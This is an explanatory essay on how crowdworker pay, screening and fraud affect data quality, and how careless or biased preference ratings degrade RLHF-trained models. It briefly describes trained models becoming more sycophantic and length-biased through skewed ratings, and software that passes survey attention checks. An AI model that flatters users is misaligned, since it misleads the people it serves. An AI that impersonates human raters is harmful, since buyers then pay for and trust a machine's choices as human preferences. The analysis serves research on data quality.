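### The fear of rejection

Mao and colleagues asked their workers why they had stopped. About a fifth were worried about the quality of their work. Some wanted to do a good job for the researchers and weren't sure they were. Others feared their work would be rejected. On Mechanical Turk, workers aren't paid for rejected work, and it lowers their approval rating, which is the share of their submissions that buyers have accepted. Many buyers turn away workers whose rating is too low. Very few workers said they stopped because they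 had reached a target for money or time.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, studied how this fear affects quality. They hired 1,000 workers for $0.50 each to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 planted typos. They told a third of the workers nothing about a bonus, promised a third an extra $1 whatever they did, and promised the rest an extra $1 if they found at least 75% of the typos that other workers found. They also told half of each group that finding a single typo would guarantee the basic $0.50. Every article had a typo in its first few lines, so these workers could secure their pay almost at once.

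The table gives the average number of typos found, relative to workers who had neither a bonus nor a guarantee.

| Bonus | Basic pay not guaranteed | Basic pay guaranteed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 (the baseline) | −1.5 |
| $1 for everyone | +1.3 | About 0 |
| $1 for finding 75% | +1.3 | No significant change from the guarantee |

Without the guarantee, paying every worker an extra $1 improved quality as much as paying the extra $1 only for good work, but it cost more. Ho and colleagues paid $1.50 per worker when everyone received the bonus and an average of $0.97 when it depended on quality, since only about half of the workers earned it.

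The guarantee made people less careful. Ho and colleagues conclude that ordinary fixed pay on Mechanical Turk is, to some degree, performance pay already, because workers believe that a buyer may reject bad work. They call this implicit performance pay. In their model, a worker chooses a level of quality q to maximize

U(q) = p × P(paid | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the basic pay, b is the bonus, and c(q) is the effort a worker needs to produce work of quality q. The two probabilities are the worker's guesses about how likely work of that quality is to earn the pay and the bonus. These guesses can be quite wrong. For example, if a buyer approves everything, a worker who doesn't know this will still be careful.

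As an invented example, suppose that a worker would need at least 10 cents to justify the extra effort of careful proofreading, and thinks it raises the chance of approval from 80% to 95%. If the task pays $0.50 on approval, care adds 7.5 cents to the worker's pay on average, which isn't enough. If it pays $1.50, care adds 22.5 cents, so the worker proofreads carefully. If the pay is guaranteed, care adds nothing, however high the pay is. Now suppose the task pays the original $0.50 plus a $1 bonus for quality, and care raises the chance of winning the bonus from 10% to 60%. Care then adds another 50 cents on average, so the worker will be careful even if the basic pay is guaranteed.

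The model fits most but not all of the results. It predicts that an unconditional extra dollar makes no difference to workers whose pay is already guaranteed, but the averages in the table imply that those who got the dollar found about 1.5 more typos than those who didn't. Perhaps some of them didn't trust the guarantee, or felt that better pay deserved better work.

In a second experiment, Ho and colleagues showed workers 20 pairs of pictures and asked which pairs were identical. Workers who knew from the start that they would earn $1.50 did about as well as workers who expected $0.50 and then got an unexpected extra dollar. Both groups did better than workers who earned only $0.50, so gratitude for a surprise probably doesn't explain the improvement. Workers who could earn the extra dollar only by getting 80% of the pairs right did best.

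Implicit performance pay, where workers expect bad work to be rejected without payment, helps explain why Anthropic's per-task raters did better than chance. It also suggests that they could become less careful over time. Raters who submit thousands of judgments will eventually learn whether anyone checks their work, and if the buyer never rejects any, they will learn that they get paid regardless of quality. The workers in these experiments couldn't learn this because they did a single short job for an unfamiliar buyer.

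Pay that doesn't depend on output need not lead to careless work. In the planet experiment, the workers paid by the minute were the most accurate of the paid groups. But their pay was not guaranteed in the sense that Ho and colleagues tested, because they could still worry that the researchers would reject the whole session.

### When trying harder makes no difference

Ho and colleagues suspected that a bonus for quality could help only on effort-responsive tasks, where trying harder produces better work. An earlier review of 74 papers on laboratory experiments, by Camerer and Hogarth (1999), had found that pay for performance improved results in such tasks, including memorizing and clerical work.

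To test this on Mechanical Turk, Ho and colleagues looked at workers with no bonus, using time spent as a rough measure of effort. Each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found in the proofreading task and 0.17 more correct answers in the picture task, the two tasks in which a bonus had improved quality.

They then tried two tasks in which workers who took longer didn't do better work. In one, 220 workers copied out handwritten text. They got about 95% of the words right without a bonus, so there was little left to improve, and a $1 bonus had no significant effect overall. In the other, 400 workers transcribed short recordings of people with heavy accents. Accuracy was only 75%, which left plenty of room to improve, but a $1 bonus made no difference at any of three accuracy targets, apparently because the workers couldn't make out the words however hard they tried.

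Ho and colleagues recommend that buyers run a small pilot at a fixed price and plot time against quality before they spend money on bonuses. This is sensible and cheap, but the result can mislead. Conscientious workers may be both slower and more accurate, in which case making everyone else slow down would help less than the plot suggests. Struggling workers may also be slow, which would make extra effort look less useful than it is. A buyer could avoid both problems by randomly assigning different minimum times, as long as workers spent the extra time examining the task.

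### Small bonuses, large bonuses and conflicting results

Shaw, Horton and Chen compared 14 incentive schemes in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011) and saw little benefit from most bonuses for quality, but these bonuses added only 3 cents to a 30-cent payment. When Ho and colleagues varied the bonus for proofreading, they similarly found that adding 5 cents to a 50-cent payment did little or nothing. Over the whole range of bonuses up to $1, each additional dollar was associated with workers finding about 1.4 more typos, but most of the gain came before the bonus reached its maximum.

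This may also explain why Yin and colleagues found no difference between bonuses of 4 and 32 cents. They paid workers a basic rate of one cent, so even the smallest bonus was four times that and may already have got workers to try as hard as they were going to. They had no group without a bonus, so their results can't show whether 4 cents was better than no bonus.

Very small payments can even lower performance. The best-known demonstration is Gneezy and Rustichini's *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000). As Ho and colleagues describe it, college students answered 50 questions from IQ tests. A large enough bonus for correct answers improved their scores, but students with a very small bonus did worse than students with none. A common explanation is that people who were answering out of interest or pride begin to see the task as paid work, and then notice that it pays badly. Psychologists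 disagree about how often this happens. The 5-cent bonus in the proofreading experiment had little effect, perhaps because Mechanical Turk workers are already working for the money.

Very small payments are probably riskier with raters who were previously unpaid. If a site starts paying its volunteers a fraction of a cent per vote, they may vote less carefully than they did for free. This is a guess, because Gneezy and Rustichini studied students answering test questions, not people voting on a public site.

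Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues (2012) gave an IQ test to Mechanical Turk workers in *Crowd IQ* and found that performance did not rise steadily with pay. Workers with high reputations did better than workers with low ones. Yin and colleagues report that very large rewards have harmed performance in some laboratory experiments outside crowd work.

Mason and Watts, and Rogstadius and colleagues, found that higher fixed pay did not improve quality, whereas Ho and colleagues found that it did. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to what workers believed about having their work rejected. They say that Rogstadius and colleagues used an easy task, on which people may do well even for low pay. Mason and Watts gave their workers extra instructions, which may have made clear what counted as acceptable work. The proofreaders in Ho and colleagues' study had no such guidance, so higher pay gave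 them more reason to guard against rejection.

This explanation is plausible, but Ho and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results. They tested one part of it directly, by guaranteeing the pay, but did not test whether clearer instructions would cancel the benefit of higher pay. In a related result, workers offered $1 for finding at least 5 typos found 1.9 fewer than workers offered $1 for finding at least 25% of the typos others found. The article had 20 typos, so 25% came to no more than 5, and the two targets were nearly the same. Workers given the 25% target didn't know how many typos there were and may have thought they needed more than 5. Those given the target of 5 read just as far into the article but did slightly worse than workers with no bonus.

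The effect of pay also depends on who the workers are. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* describes research in which the most and least engaged workers didn't respond to financial incentives, while those in the middle did better work when paid more. An experiment made up mostly of workers from either extreme could find no effect of pay even if pay strongly affects everyone else.

### Is comparing two answers effort-responsive?

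Whether more time would help raters depends on the prompt. Ho and colleagues recommend running a pilot, but no one seems to have done this on a broad range of preference data. Their four tasks do suggest where more time would help.

| Type of comparison | Would more time help? | Similar task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One answer is plainly bad | Hardly, because a glance is enough | Clear handwriting |
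| The answers contain claims to look up, code to run or links to open | Yes, if the rater does the checking | Proofreading |
| The question is beyond the rater's knowledge | Not much | Heavily accented speech |
| Both answers are good and differ in style | A little, but no one can score the result | None of the four |

Rushing is likely to do the most harm in the second row, because a hurried rater can do worse than chance. In Anthropic's example of the dog and the cat, a coin toss would pick the worse answer half the time, but a rater who skims will probably pick it more often because of its made-up statistic. Anthropic's raters liked answers with dead links, which they could have caught with one click.

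Extra attention would probably improve many ordinary comparisons too, since Stiennon and colleagues settled most of their disagreements by discussing them. But discussion adds a second person's view as well as extra attention, and a rater who rereads alone may miss the same thing again.

Harris (2011) studied a task closer to a rater's work, since reading a résumé and forming an opinion of it is a lot like doing the same with a chatbot's answer. Ho and colleagues report that he asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge how relevant résumés were, and that paying for good performance raised both the quality of their judgments and the time they took. But Harris could reward accuracy only because he had some standard to measure it against.

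Changing how raters are paid is unlikely to help much with questions beyond their knowledge. Someone who can't follow a proof won't judge it well, even with an hour to spend on it and a good wage. The buyer needs a rater who knows the subject, which is consistent with the shift towards experts in the market for AI training work.

A buyer running a pilot to learn how much of their own data depends on raters' effort will have trouble measuring quality. Most gold questions are so easy that raters would score highly whether or not they hurried, as with the handwriting, and the buyer might wrongly conclude that effort doesn't matter. A better test would use pairs with planted faults, some harder to spot than others, such as a wrong date in one answer or a bug in one program. This wouldn't cover matters of taste, but it would at least show whether raters are reading.

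No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people to per-judgment or hourly pay and had them compare AI answers. None appears to have varied the pay per judgment and measured the quality of the resulting preference data, either. Cost can't be the main obstacle, because the wages for Mao and colleagues' main experiment came to roughly $660 at the rates and speeds they reported.

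## What went wrong with data quality on Mechanical Turk, and does AI rating work share it?

Mao, Ho and their colleagues published their pay experiments between 2013 and 2015, when most researchers still trusted data from Mechanical Turk. Many stopped trusting it in 2018, and Amazon closed the marketplace permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026). Paying a fixed price per task can't fully explain the decline in data quality, because buyers who offered the same price on the same marketplace got much better or much worse work depending on how they screened workers.

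### How the marketplace worked

Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* required buyers to have "good cause" for rejecting a task, and buyers did not pay for rejected tasks. If a buyer did nothing for 30 days, the system approved the work automatically. The agreement also forbade workers to share accounts or use automated methods in place of their own judgment, but Amazon took no responsibility for screening workers or settling disputes.

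The main protection against bad workers was the approval rating, the percentage of a worker's submitted tasks that had been approved. Social scientists commonly required a rating of at least 95%, and often 100 completed tasks as well. But *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* points out that universities generally expect researchers to pay everyone who finishes a study, however bad the answers, so a careless worker's rating can stay high. Someone could do 950 tasks for researchers who approve everything and 50 for buyers who check the answers and reject them all, and still have a 95% rating.

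Mechanical Turk workers earned an average of $2 to $5 an hour, and only 4% earned more than the US federal minimum wage, according to earlier research cited in *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation* (2021). In the "market for lemons" argument, careful workers leave when pay is this low, but some of them had no alternative. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) describes starting on the site in 2015 after a serious illness, when few employers offered remote work, and relying on it as a full-time job. Kauffman rejects the argument from Amazon's defenders that workers chose to accept the pay, saying they had no meaningful choice.

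### The bad answers of 2018

In the summer of 2018, researchers who ran surveys on Mechanical Turk suddenly began to get nonsense answers. A respondent might write "NICE" when asked what a survey was about, or give "Texas, Texas" as a home address. In *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020) found that many people abroad were taking surveys meant for Americans, often through a rented server that hid their location. They found few signs of the bots that many researchers had suspected.

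Kennedy and colleagues re-examined 38 of their own surveys, which had 24,930 respondents in total. They had asked for American workers with approval ratings of at least 95%. In the summer and fall of 2018, about 20% of respondents were either hiding their location or visibly outside the United States. The share had already passed 15% in April 2015, well before the problem caused alarm.

Among respondents whose foreign location was visible, the largest groups were in Venezuela (18%) and India (12%). *How the Venezuelan economic crisis is undermining social science research about everything* (Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues, 2018) connected the Venezuelan responses to the collapse of the country's economy. Getting an account was not very hard. Applicants had to give a name, an email address, a password and a country of residence, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's help page. Americans also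 had to supply bank and tax details, but a person abroad could buy an account from an American or have a relative sign up.

Kennedy and colleagues then tested how bad these respondents' answers were. In two surveys, they checked whether people gave an age that matched their year of birth, named a real place as their home, later recognized that place in a list, described the survey sensibly and left intelligible comments. The table shows the share who failed at least one check.

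| Respondents | August 2018 survey ($0.75) | September 2018 survey ($2.00) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apparently in the United States | 2.8% | 8.6% |
| Location hidden by a rented server | 23.9% | 48.2% |
| Visibly abroad | 32.0% | 31.9% |

The better-paid survey, run in September, also drew a larger share of suspect accounts, about 27% compared with 18%, counting a few uncertain cases. Higher pay may attract fraud, but the difference could equally be because the September survey did not require workers to have completed 100 tasks.

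People who hid their location spent an average of 135 seconds on four questions about American politics, compared with 30 seconds for respondents who appeared to be genuine, and still got fewer right. Kennedy and colleagues suspect they were looking up the answers to pass as Americans. If so, they put effort into the questions most likely to expose them, and gold questions that look like tests may miss raters who skimp on the rest of the work.

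Location fraud accounts for only part of the bad data. The September survey contained two items that told people which answer to give, and barely half of respondents followed both instructions. Judging from the reported figures, about 63% of those who failed at least one item were apparently genuine Americans. Dropping everyone who failed either item would have cut the share of suspect accounts only from 27% to 17%. A buyer therefore needs separate checks for attention and identity.

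For *An MTurk Crisis?* (2020), Chmielewski and Kucker collected data in four waves before, during and after the summer of 2018. That summer, more people failed their validity checks, a standard personality questionnaire became less reliable, and some well-established findings failed to replicate. Screening out bad respondents reduced these problems.

Kennedy and colleagues kept most suspect accounts out without changing the pay. In October 2018 they warned workers to turn off any software that hid their location, then checked each worker's IP address before the survey began. The system blocked 85 of the 406 people who tried to enter. One complained that they were an American living abroad, and nobody used the appeal process.

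### The same price for better workers

*Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) provides the best evidence that pay wasn't the main problem. Douglas and colleagues recruited about 500 people from each of three sources and paid each person $0.96 for a survey expected to take eight minutes. One group came directly from Mechanical Turk, another came from Prolific, and the third was made up of Mechanical Turk workers hired through CloudResearch, a company that keeps its own list of approved workers and blocks suspicious locations. Participants in all three groups needed a 95% approval rating and 100 completed surveys.

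| Measure | Mechanical Turk | Mechanical Turk through CloudResearch | Prolific |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remembered a color named in the consent form | 76% | 96% | 99% |
| Remembered which video they had watched | 52% | 82% | 83% |
| Correlation between two answers to the same question | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Median time taken | 10.3 minutes | 9.5 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| Passed as a high-quality respondent | 26% | 62% | 68% |
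| Buyer's cost per high-quality respondent | $4.36 | $2.00 | $1.90 |

The overall standard was strict. High-quality respondents could fail at most one of five attention checks and had to take at least three minutes. They also could not share an apparent location with anyone else or tick a box admitting that their data was poor. Someone could fall short of this standard and still give useful answers, so the 26% does not mean that three-quarters of the data was worthless. But the workers hired through CloudResearch did better on nearly every measure for the same pay.

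Unscreened workers gave worse answers, but the typical one took slightly longer than the typical screened worker, so a minimum time per item would have caught few of them. The longer times are surprising if these workers were rushing, but perhaps some had several surveys open at once.

These results don't rule out piece rates as a cause of poor data, because all three groups earned a fixed sum per survey and there was no group paid by the hour for comparison. Douglas and colleagues also tested university students, who earned course credit instead of money, and 53% of them met the standard.

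Webb and Tangney (2022) ran a mental-health questionnaire on Mechanical Turk and concluded that only 14 of 529 respondents (2.6%) were human. Cuskley and Sulik (2024) object in *The burden for high-quality online data collection lies with researchers* that readers have applied this figure to the whole marketplace, although Webb and Tangney said they were not assessing all of its data.

*Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk* (Kay, 2025) reports a simpler test. Participants rated themselves on 27 pairs of opposite statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one should disagree with the other, so the ratings should be negatively correlated. Most pairs were negatively correlated on Prolific and Connect, another platform, but more than 96% were positively correlated on Mechanical Turk. Neither attention checks nor recruiting workers with high ratings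 fixed the problem. Douglas and colleagues got better results from CloudResearch's list, probably because the company vetted workers itself instead of relying on Amazon's ratings.

Kay's result also counts against the assumption that careless raters answer at random. Random answers produce a correlation of about zero, so a positive correlation requires a habit, such as agreeing with everything. In preference rating, the closest equivalent is always clicking the answer on the left. A buyer can make that habit equivalent to random choice by showing the two answers in random order, but this doesn't correct for a habit of picking the longer answer.

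### Which of these faults come from the way of paying?

Per-judgment pay directly causes some inattention, as the planet-hunting experiment showed. Hourly pay would remove the incentive to rush but not the boredom, and bored people paid by the hour also fail attention checks.

Low earnings are a separate issue from paying per judgment, because a buyer can set a price per item that works out to $20 an hour or pay an hourly wage of $3.

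Buyers who approved everything inflated the approval ratings. This is especially harmful when the price is fixed, because workers are then in effect guaranteed their pay, and that guarantee made the proofreaders in Ho and colleagues' study less careful.

Weak identity checks are what made fraud possible, and per-judgment pay made it profitable. A person with five accounts can take five times as many tasks, and nobody needs to see them work. But hourly pay can reward the same trick even more. Someone who logs in to five accounts at once on a wage of $18 an hour bills $90 for each hour, and does not even have to produce five times as many judgments unless the buyer counts them. Hourly pay protects a buyer from multiple accounts only if the buyer knows who is working and watches what they do. (Several accounts that coordinate their votes to steer a result are a different problem, which a later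 section covers.)

### Raters who let a language model answer

Since 2022, language models have given workers who want to get paid without doing the work a better option than clicking at random. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West had 44 Mechanical Turk workers summarize the abstracts of medical papers. They recorded keystrokes to detect pasted text and trained a classifier to recognize machine-written summaries. They estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

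Three years later, The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) reported this finding under a heading about nearly half of the workers using AI. The heading overstates the finding, because the study had few participants, 46% was its upper estimate, and summarizing a medical abstract is the kind of tedious writing people use chatbots for.

Other platforms have the same problem. In a follow-up on Prolific, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used a large language model for a summarization task. Asking workers not to use one and disabling copy and paste cut that share roughly in half.

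These workers still read the task and pasted in the answer themselves. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that completes whole surveys on its own. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials, at a cost of about five cents per survey. If a survey pays $1.50, whoever runs the program keeps about $1.45, and can repeat this with every account they have. The paper doesn't measure how many such programs are already in use. But attention checks assume that software is worse than people at following odd instructions, and this is no longer true.

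The estimates for summaries don't carry over to preference data. Comparing two answers takes less writing than summarizing, so a model saves the rater less work, but cheating is also harder to detect because a click involves no pasting and leaves no prose for a classifier to examine. The incentive to use a model also depends on how the buyer pays. Raters paid per judgment can use a model to submit far more judgments and earn more, while hourly raters gain free time and earn more only if they use it for a second job.

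When raters use a chatbot to choose, the buyer pays human prices for the chatbot's choices instead of learning what people prefer. Those choices may well be better than a hurried person's, especially when one answer contains a false claim. These raters would also do well on the usual checks. Two raters who paste every pair into the same chatbot will agree with each other more often than two careful people, and will pass most gold questions. A buyer who keeps the raters with the highest agreement may end up selecting for chatbot users, although some peer-scoring rules, covered later, try to detect machine-made labels.

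### Mechanical Turk workers as judges of generated text

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, studied how people rate stories written by language models, which is closer to preference rating than surveys and typos are. They reviewed 45 papers that evaluated stories, poems and similar text, and found that the vast majority left out crucial details about their Mechanical Turk tasks. They also had Mechanical Turk workers and English teachers rate stories, some written by people and some by a model. The teachers rated the human stories higher. The workers rated the two kinds about the same, even after strict screening, and even though the models of 2021 wrote far worse stories than today's.

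The workers did better when they saw a model's story alongside a human one. This is encouraging for preference data, whose raters always see two answers side by side. But a well-written human story gives raters a standard to judge by, whereas two answers from the same model may share the same faults.

*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, describes similar problems. Clark and colleagues (2021) found that Mechanical Turk raters tended to judge a text's form rather than its content. Other researchers concluded that crowd workers could judge some qualities of a summary but that experts should judge its usefulness.

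Pay doesn't account for all of this. English teachers know more about writing than most people, and would probably have done better than the crowd workers at the same piece rate. Karpinska and colleagues also interviewed the teachers, who found model-generated text difficult to rate too.

### How Anthropic chose its raters

Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness data is the best-documented preference data from Mechanical Turk, and the company avoided several of the marketplace's faults. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic invited only US workers who held Amazon's "master" qualification. It also tried the general and international pools and saw considerably lower quality in spot checks, though it made no systematic comparison.

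About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the early data, so Anthropic looked closely at those 20 and ignored the rest. It kept the ones whose conversations with the model were varied and sophisticated, on the theory that people who write well also judge well, and banned a few whose work was very poor. The chosen workers joined a Slack channel where they could report problems, including unfair pay. Anthropic vetted its hourly raters from Upwork in a similarly light way.

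Unlike someone taking an anonymous 75-cent survey, these raters corresponded with Anthropic for months and stood to lose steady work if it dropped them. They would have found it hard to keep using borrowed accounts or submitting machine-written nonsense, because somebody was reading their long conversations. But a rater could hold an interesting conversation and still choose between the answers carelessly, and Anthropic did not select raters on the quality of their choices.

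The raters' 63% agreement with the researchers is weak evidence of careless rating, although Bai and colleagues call it poor compared with OpenAI's results. They measured it on about 320 comparisons, which gives a margin of error of around five percentage points, and suspected that the sample was unrepresentative. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, as one would expect if some of the raters' mistakes were random, because random mistakes partly cancel out in training.

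The dead links are also weaker evidence against per-judgment pay than they seem. Anthropic told its raters that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. It had more or less allowed them to skip checking links, and hourly raters with the same instructions might have skipped it too. Since the 63% covers raters from both marketplaces, it can't show whether those on hourly pay did any better.

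### Spam and time limits at AI data companies

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers in July 2026, citing only an "assessment" of its programs. Krista Pawloski, an organizer with the workers' group Turkopticon, blamed a long decline in which Amazon invested little and workers moved to rivals. So the closure isn't evidence that bad data caused the marketplace to fail. Its work has moved to companies such as Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific, according to The Next Web, and those companies have some of the same problems.

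In June 2025, the business magazine Inc. reported on internal documents from a Scale AI program that trained Google's models in 2023 and 2024. The program was supposed to use experts, but according to the documents, people without the right qualifications got in, and some submitted gibberish, false information or text from ChatGPT. Scale replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had safeguards to remove spam before any data reached customers. Both accounts could be true, because a company can have a serious spam problem and still catch most of it before delivery.

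Time pressure also affects hourly raters. In September 2025, The Guardian interviewed people who rated answers from Google's AI for the contractor GlobalLogic, for wages starting at $16 an hour. One described having to finish each task within ten minutes. Another said the limit dropped from 30 minutes to 15 for tasks that could involve reading and fact-checking about 500 words. Google replied that the ratings are one of many pieces of information it uses to measure its systems and do not directly affect its models. GlobalLogic declined to comment.

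A ten-minute limit on each task brings back much of the pressure of a piece rate, since $16 an hour then works out to $2.67 per task. Comparisons of hourly and per-judgment pay should therefore account for how many judgments the hourly raters must complete.

Neither report gives a rate of bad judgments, and Mechanical Turk's rates are no substitute. Kennedy and colleagues' 20% and Douglas and colleagues' 26% come from strangers taking a single survey on a site that hardly screened them. Many AI raters now pass tests, verify their identity and work for weeks on an hourly wage, so they could be much more careful. But the work could also attract more determined cheats, because an expert's account that bills $90 an hour is worth far more to an impostor than a Mechanical Turk account that earned $2 to $5.

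## How much do careless judgments harm the trained model?

Collecting more judgments can make up for random carelessness but not for a shortcut that raters share, so the harm depends on the direction of the errors as well as their number.

### What random carelessness costs

In the effort model, a rater judges carefully with probability η and otherwise picks one of the two answers at random. Suppose 60% of careful raters prefer answer A to answer B. If raters are always careful (η = 1), A gets about 60% of the votes, ten percentage points more than an even split. If η is 0.5, A gets about 55%, five points more than an even split.

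The random error in the count doesn't shrink with it. With n judgments on a fairly close pair, A's share typically strays from its expected value by about 0.5/√n, which is five points for 100 judgments. The careful raters' lead is then twice the typical error. For the half-careful raters' lead to stand out as clearly, the typical error has to fall to 2.5 points, and that takes 400 judgments. In general,

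lead ÷ typical error = η(p − 1/2) ÷ (0.5/√n) = 2η(p − 1/2)√n

An effort rate of η multiplies the number of judgments needed, n, by 1/η². When η halves, √n has to double, so n quadruples. If careful judgments cost $1.20 each, judgments made at an effort rate of one half are cheaper overall only if they cost less than $0.30 each.

The table also gives the flip rate, the share of judgments that carelessness reverses. It is half the share of judgments made by coin toss, because half of the tosses land on the answer the rater would have chosen anyway.

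| Effort rate η | Flip rate | Judgments needed to replace one careful judgment | Break-even price, relative to a careful judgment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 10% | 1.6 | 64% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 2.8 | 36% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 6.3 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 25 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 100 | 1% |

A proof about DPO points to the same rule. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, studied a version of the method that corrects for a known flip rate ε. For a simplified kind of model with d adjustable parameters, they showed that the shortfall from the best possible model grows no faster than

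1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n)

If careless judgments are coin tosses, ε = (1 − η)/2, so 1 − 2ε = η. Keeping this limit constant therefore again takes 1/η² times as many judgments as when η = 1.

At a fixed price per judgment, careless raters are paid the same as careful ones, so the buyer gets no discount for careless work. Switching from hourly pay to pay per judgment can lower the price, however. In the planet-hunting experiment, a graph cost about 28% less when workers were paid per graph. By this arithmetic, which squares the effort rate, a buyer should accept that discount only if the effort rate falls by less than about 15%, since 0.85² is about 0.72.

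Careless judgments can make a dataset less useful even when they are free. If a buyer adds 500 random judgments to 1,000 careful ones and can't tell them apart, the average effort rate drops to two-thirds, and the 1,500 judgments are only as useful as 1,500 × (2/3)², or about 667, careful ones. Adding a few judgments from a less careful rater helps only if that rater's effort rate is more than half the average of the others. This may be why Stiennon and colleagues saw no improvement when they left out the raters with the lowest agreement. If those raters were about half as careful as the rest, dropping them would have made almost no difference.

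### Errors that lean one way

Now suppose that rushed raters pick the longer answer instead of tossing a coin. If s is the chance that the shortcut picks A, then A's share of the votes is

ηp + (1 − η)s

If raters toss a coin, s is 1/2. If they pick the longer answer and A is the shorter one, s is 0. Then, when 60% of careful people prefer A and raters use this shortcut for half their judgments (η = 0.5), A gets 30% of the votes. Collecting 10,000 judgments instead of 100 only makes the buyer more confident in the wrong answer. On this pair, most votes go against A once raters use the shortcut for more than one judgment in six.

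A reward model trained on many such pairs gives extra points for length, and reinforcement learning can then magnify a small bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a paper on how raters' condition and surroundings affect their choices, gives the example of a preference shifting from 50% to 53%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the favoured answer then leads by 0.12 points. In the standard theory of RLHF, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.12/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for differing from the starting model. If the starting model gave both answers equally often, the trained model gives the favoured answer 56% of the time when β is 0.5 and 77% of the time when β is 0.1.

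Coin tosses have a milder effect because they shrink the gaps between scores without reordering them. In the first section's example, careful raters picked A 73% of the time and the score gap was 1. With an effort rate of 0.5, raters pick A about 62% of the time and the gap falls to 0.47. A developer can partly compensate by lowering β. Lowering β doesn't correct a bias towards length, because that bias gives the wrong answers the highest scores.

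*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the effect of raters favouring answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. On average, this bias tilts the reward model towards agreement, and optimization can then make flattery more common. The analysis excludes sampling error, so collecting more judgments would not remove the problem.

There is less direct evidence that raters' shortcuts have this effect. *SLiC-HF* (2023) trained a model to summarize using human preferences and found that the model's summaries grew longer, as Stiennon and colleagues had found before. But people may prefer longer summaries because they contain more information. Anthropic's raters are a clearer case because they often liked answers with dead links, which no careful reader wants.

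*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human preferences with the built-in score for tasks in which a simulated robot hand handles a pen. The human choices contradicted the score 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other. Random choices would contradict it about half the time, so these raters may have relied on a misleading visual cue. The score may also be a poor measure of what a person would call good handling.

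No published experiment appears to have given preference raters different time limits and measured which way their errors leaned. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that time pressure encourages people to judge by superficial features, and recommend pay that doesn't penalize careful deliberation, but they didn't test either point. The closest evidence is still the planet-hunting study, in which workers paid per graph hurried and missed the most on the hardest graphs. Raters who deliberately steer a model also make errors that lean one way, as a later section explains.

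### Experiments with spoiled labels

Researchers have measured the harm by reversing some of the choices in a dataset and training a model on the altered data. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) did this with Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, added errors to the choices those scores implied, and used DPO to train a smaller model on the resulting data. They then counted how often the trained model beat the starting model.

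Below a 30% flip rate, each ten-point increase in the flip rate reduced the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could reduce it by 20 to 30 points. The 30-point drop cited in the paper's abstract applies only in this higher range. Training still helped at a 45% flip rate, but training on entirely random choices made the model slightly worse.

The 1/η² rule explains much of this pattern. Raising the share of flipped judgments from zero to 10% removes about a third of the data's value, while raising it from 30% to 40% removes three-quarters of the value remaining at 30%.

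Gao and colleagues also concluded that the type of noise made little difference. They tested random flips, errors concentrated on close pairs, and errors caused by random mistakes in the scores. None of these favours a particular kind of answer, so the conclusion doesn't cover raters' shortcuts that do.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, found reward models to be more robust. When they flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets, reward models of various sizes kept 79 to 95% of their peak accuracy. Keeping 79% is less impressive than it sounds, because random guessing is right half the time. If peak accuracy were 70%, guessing would already achieve 71% of it.

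One reason is that these tests count only which answer gets the higher score. Shen and colleagues found that flipped labels pushed the predicted probabilities towards 50%, as the effort model implies, but usually left the better answer slightly ahead. Another is that the datasets were larger than they needed to be. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that doubling their data improved accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points. By the 1/η² rule, a 30% flip rate leaves 16% of the data's value, equivalent to halving the dataset two to three times. At 1.1 points per halving, accuracy would fall by about three points.

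*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar result for random labels. A reward model still got 80% of a standard benchmark right when a quarter of its training labels were random. With only random labels it scored 53%, close to guessing. The paper also reports robustness to "systematic" noise, but this appears to mean raters who use the whole rating scale too generously or too harshly, not raters who favour one kind of answer.

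Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) report the steepest losses in *When Human Preferences Flip*. They reversed every label in certain kinds of pair, chosen partly by the length of the answers, and trained a small model with DPO. The table compares the share of unseen pairs the model ranked correctly with how often its own answers beat the starting model's.

| Flip rate | UltraFeedback: accuracy | UltraFeedback: win rate | HH_Golden: accuracy | HH_Golden: win rate |
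| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
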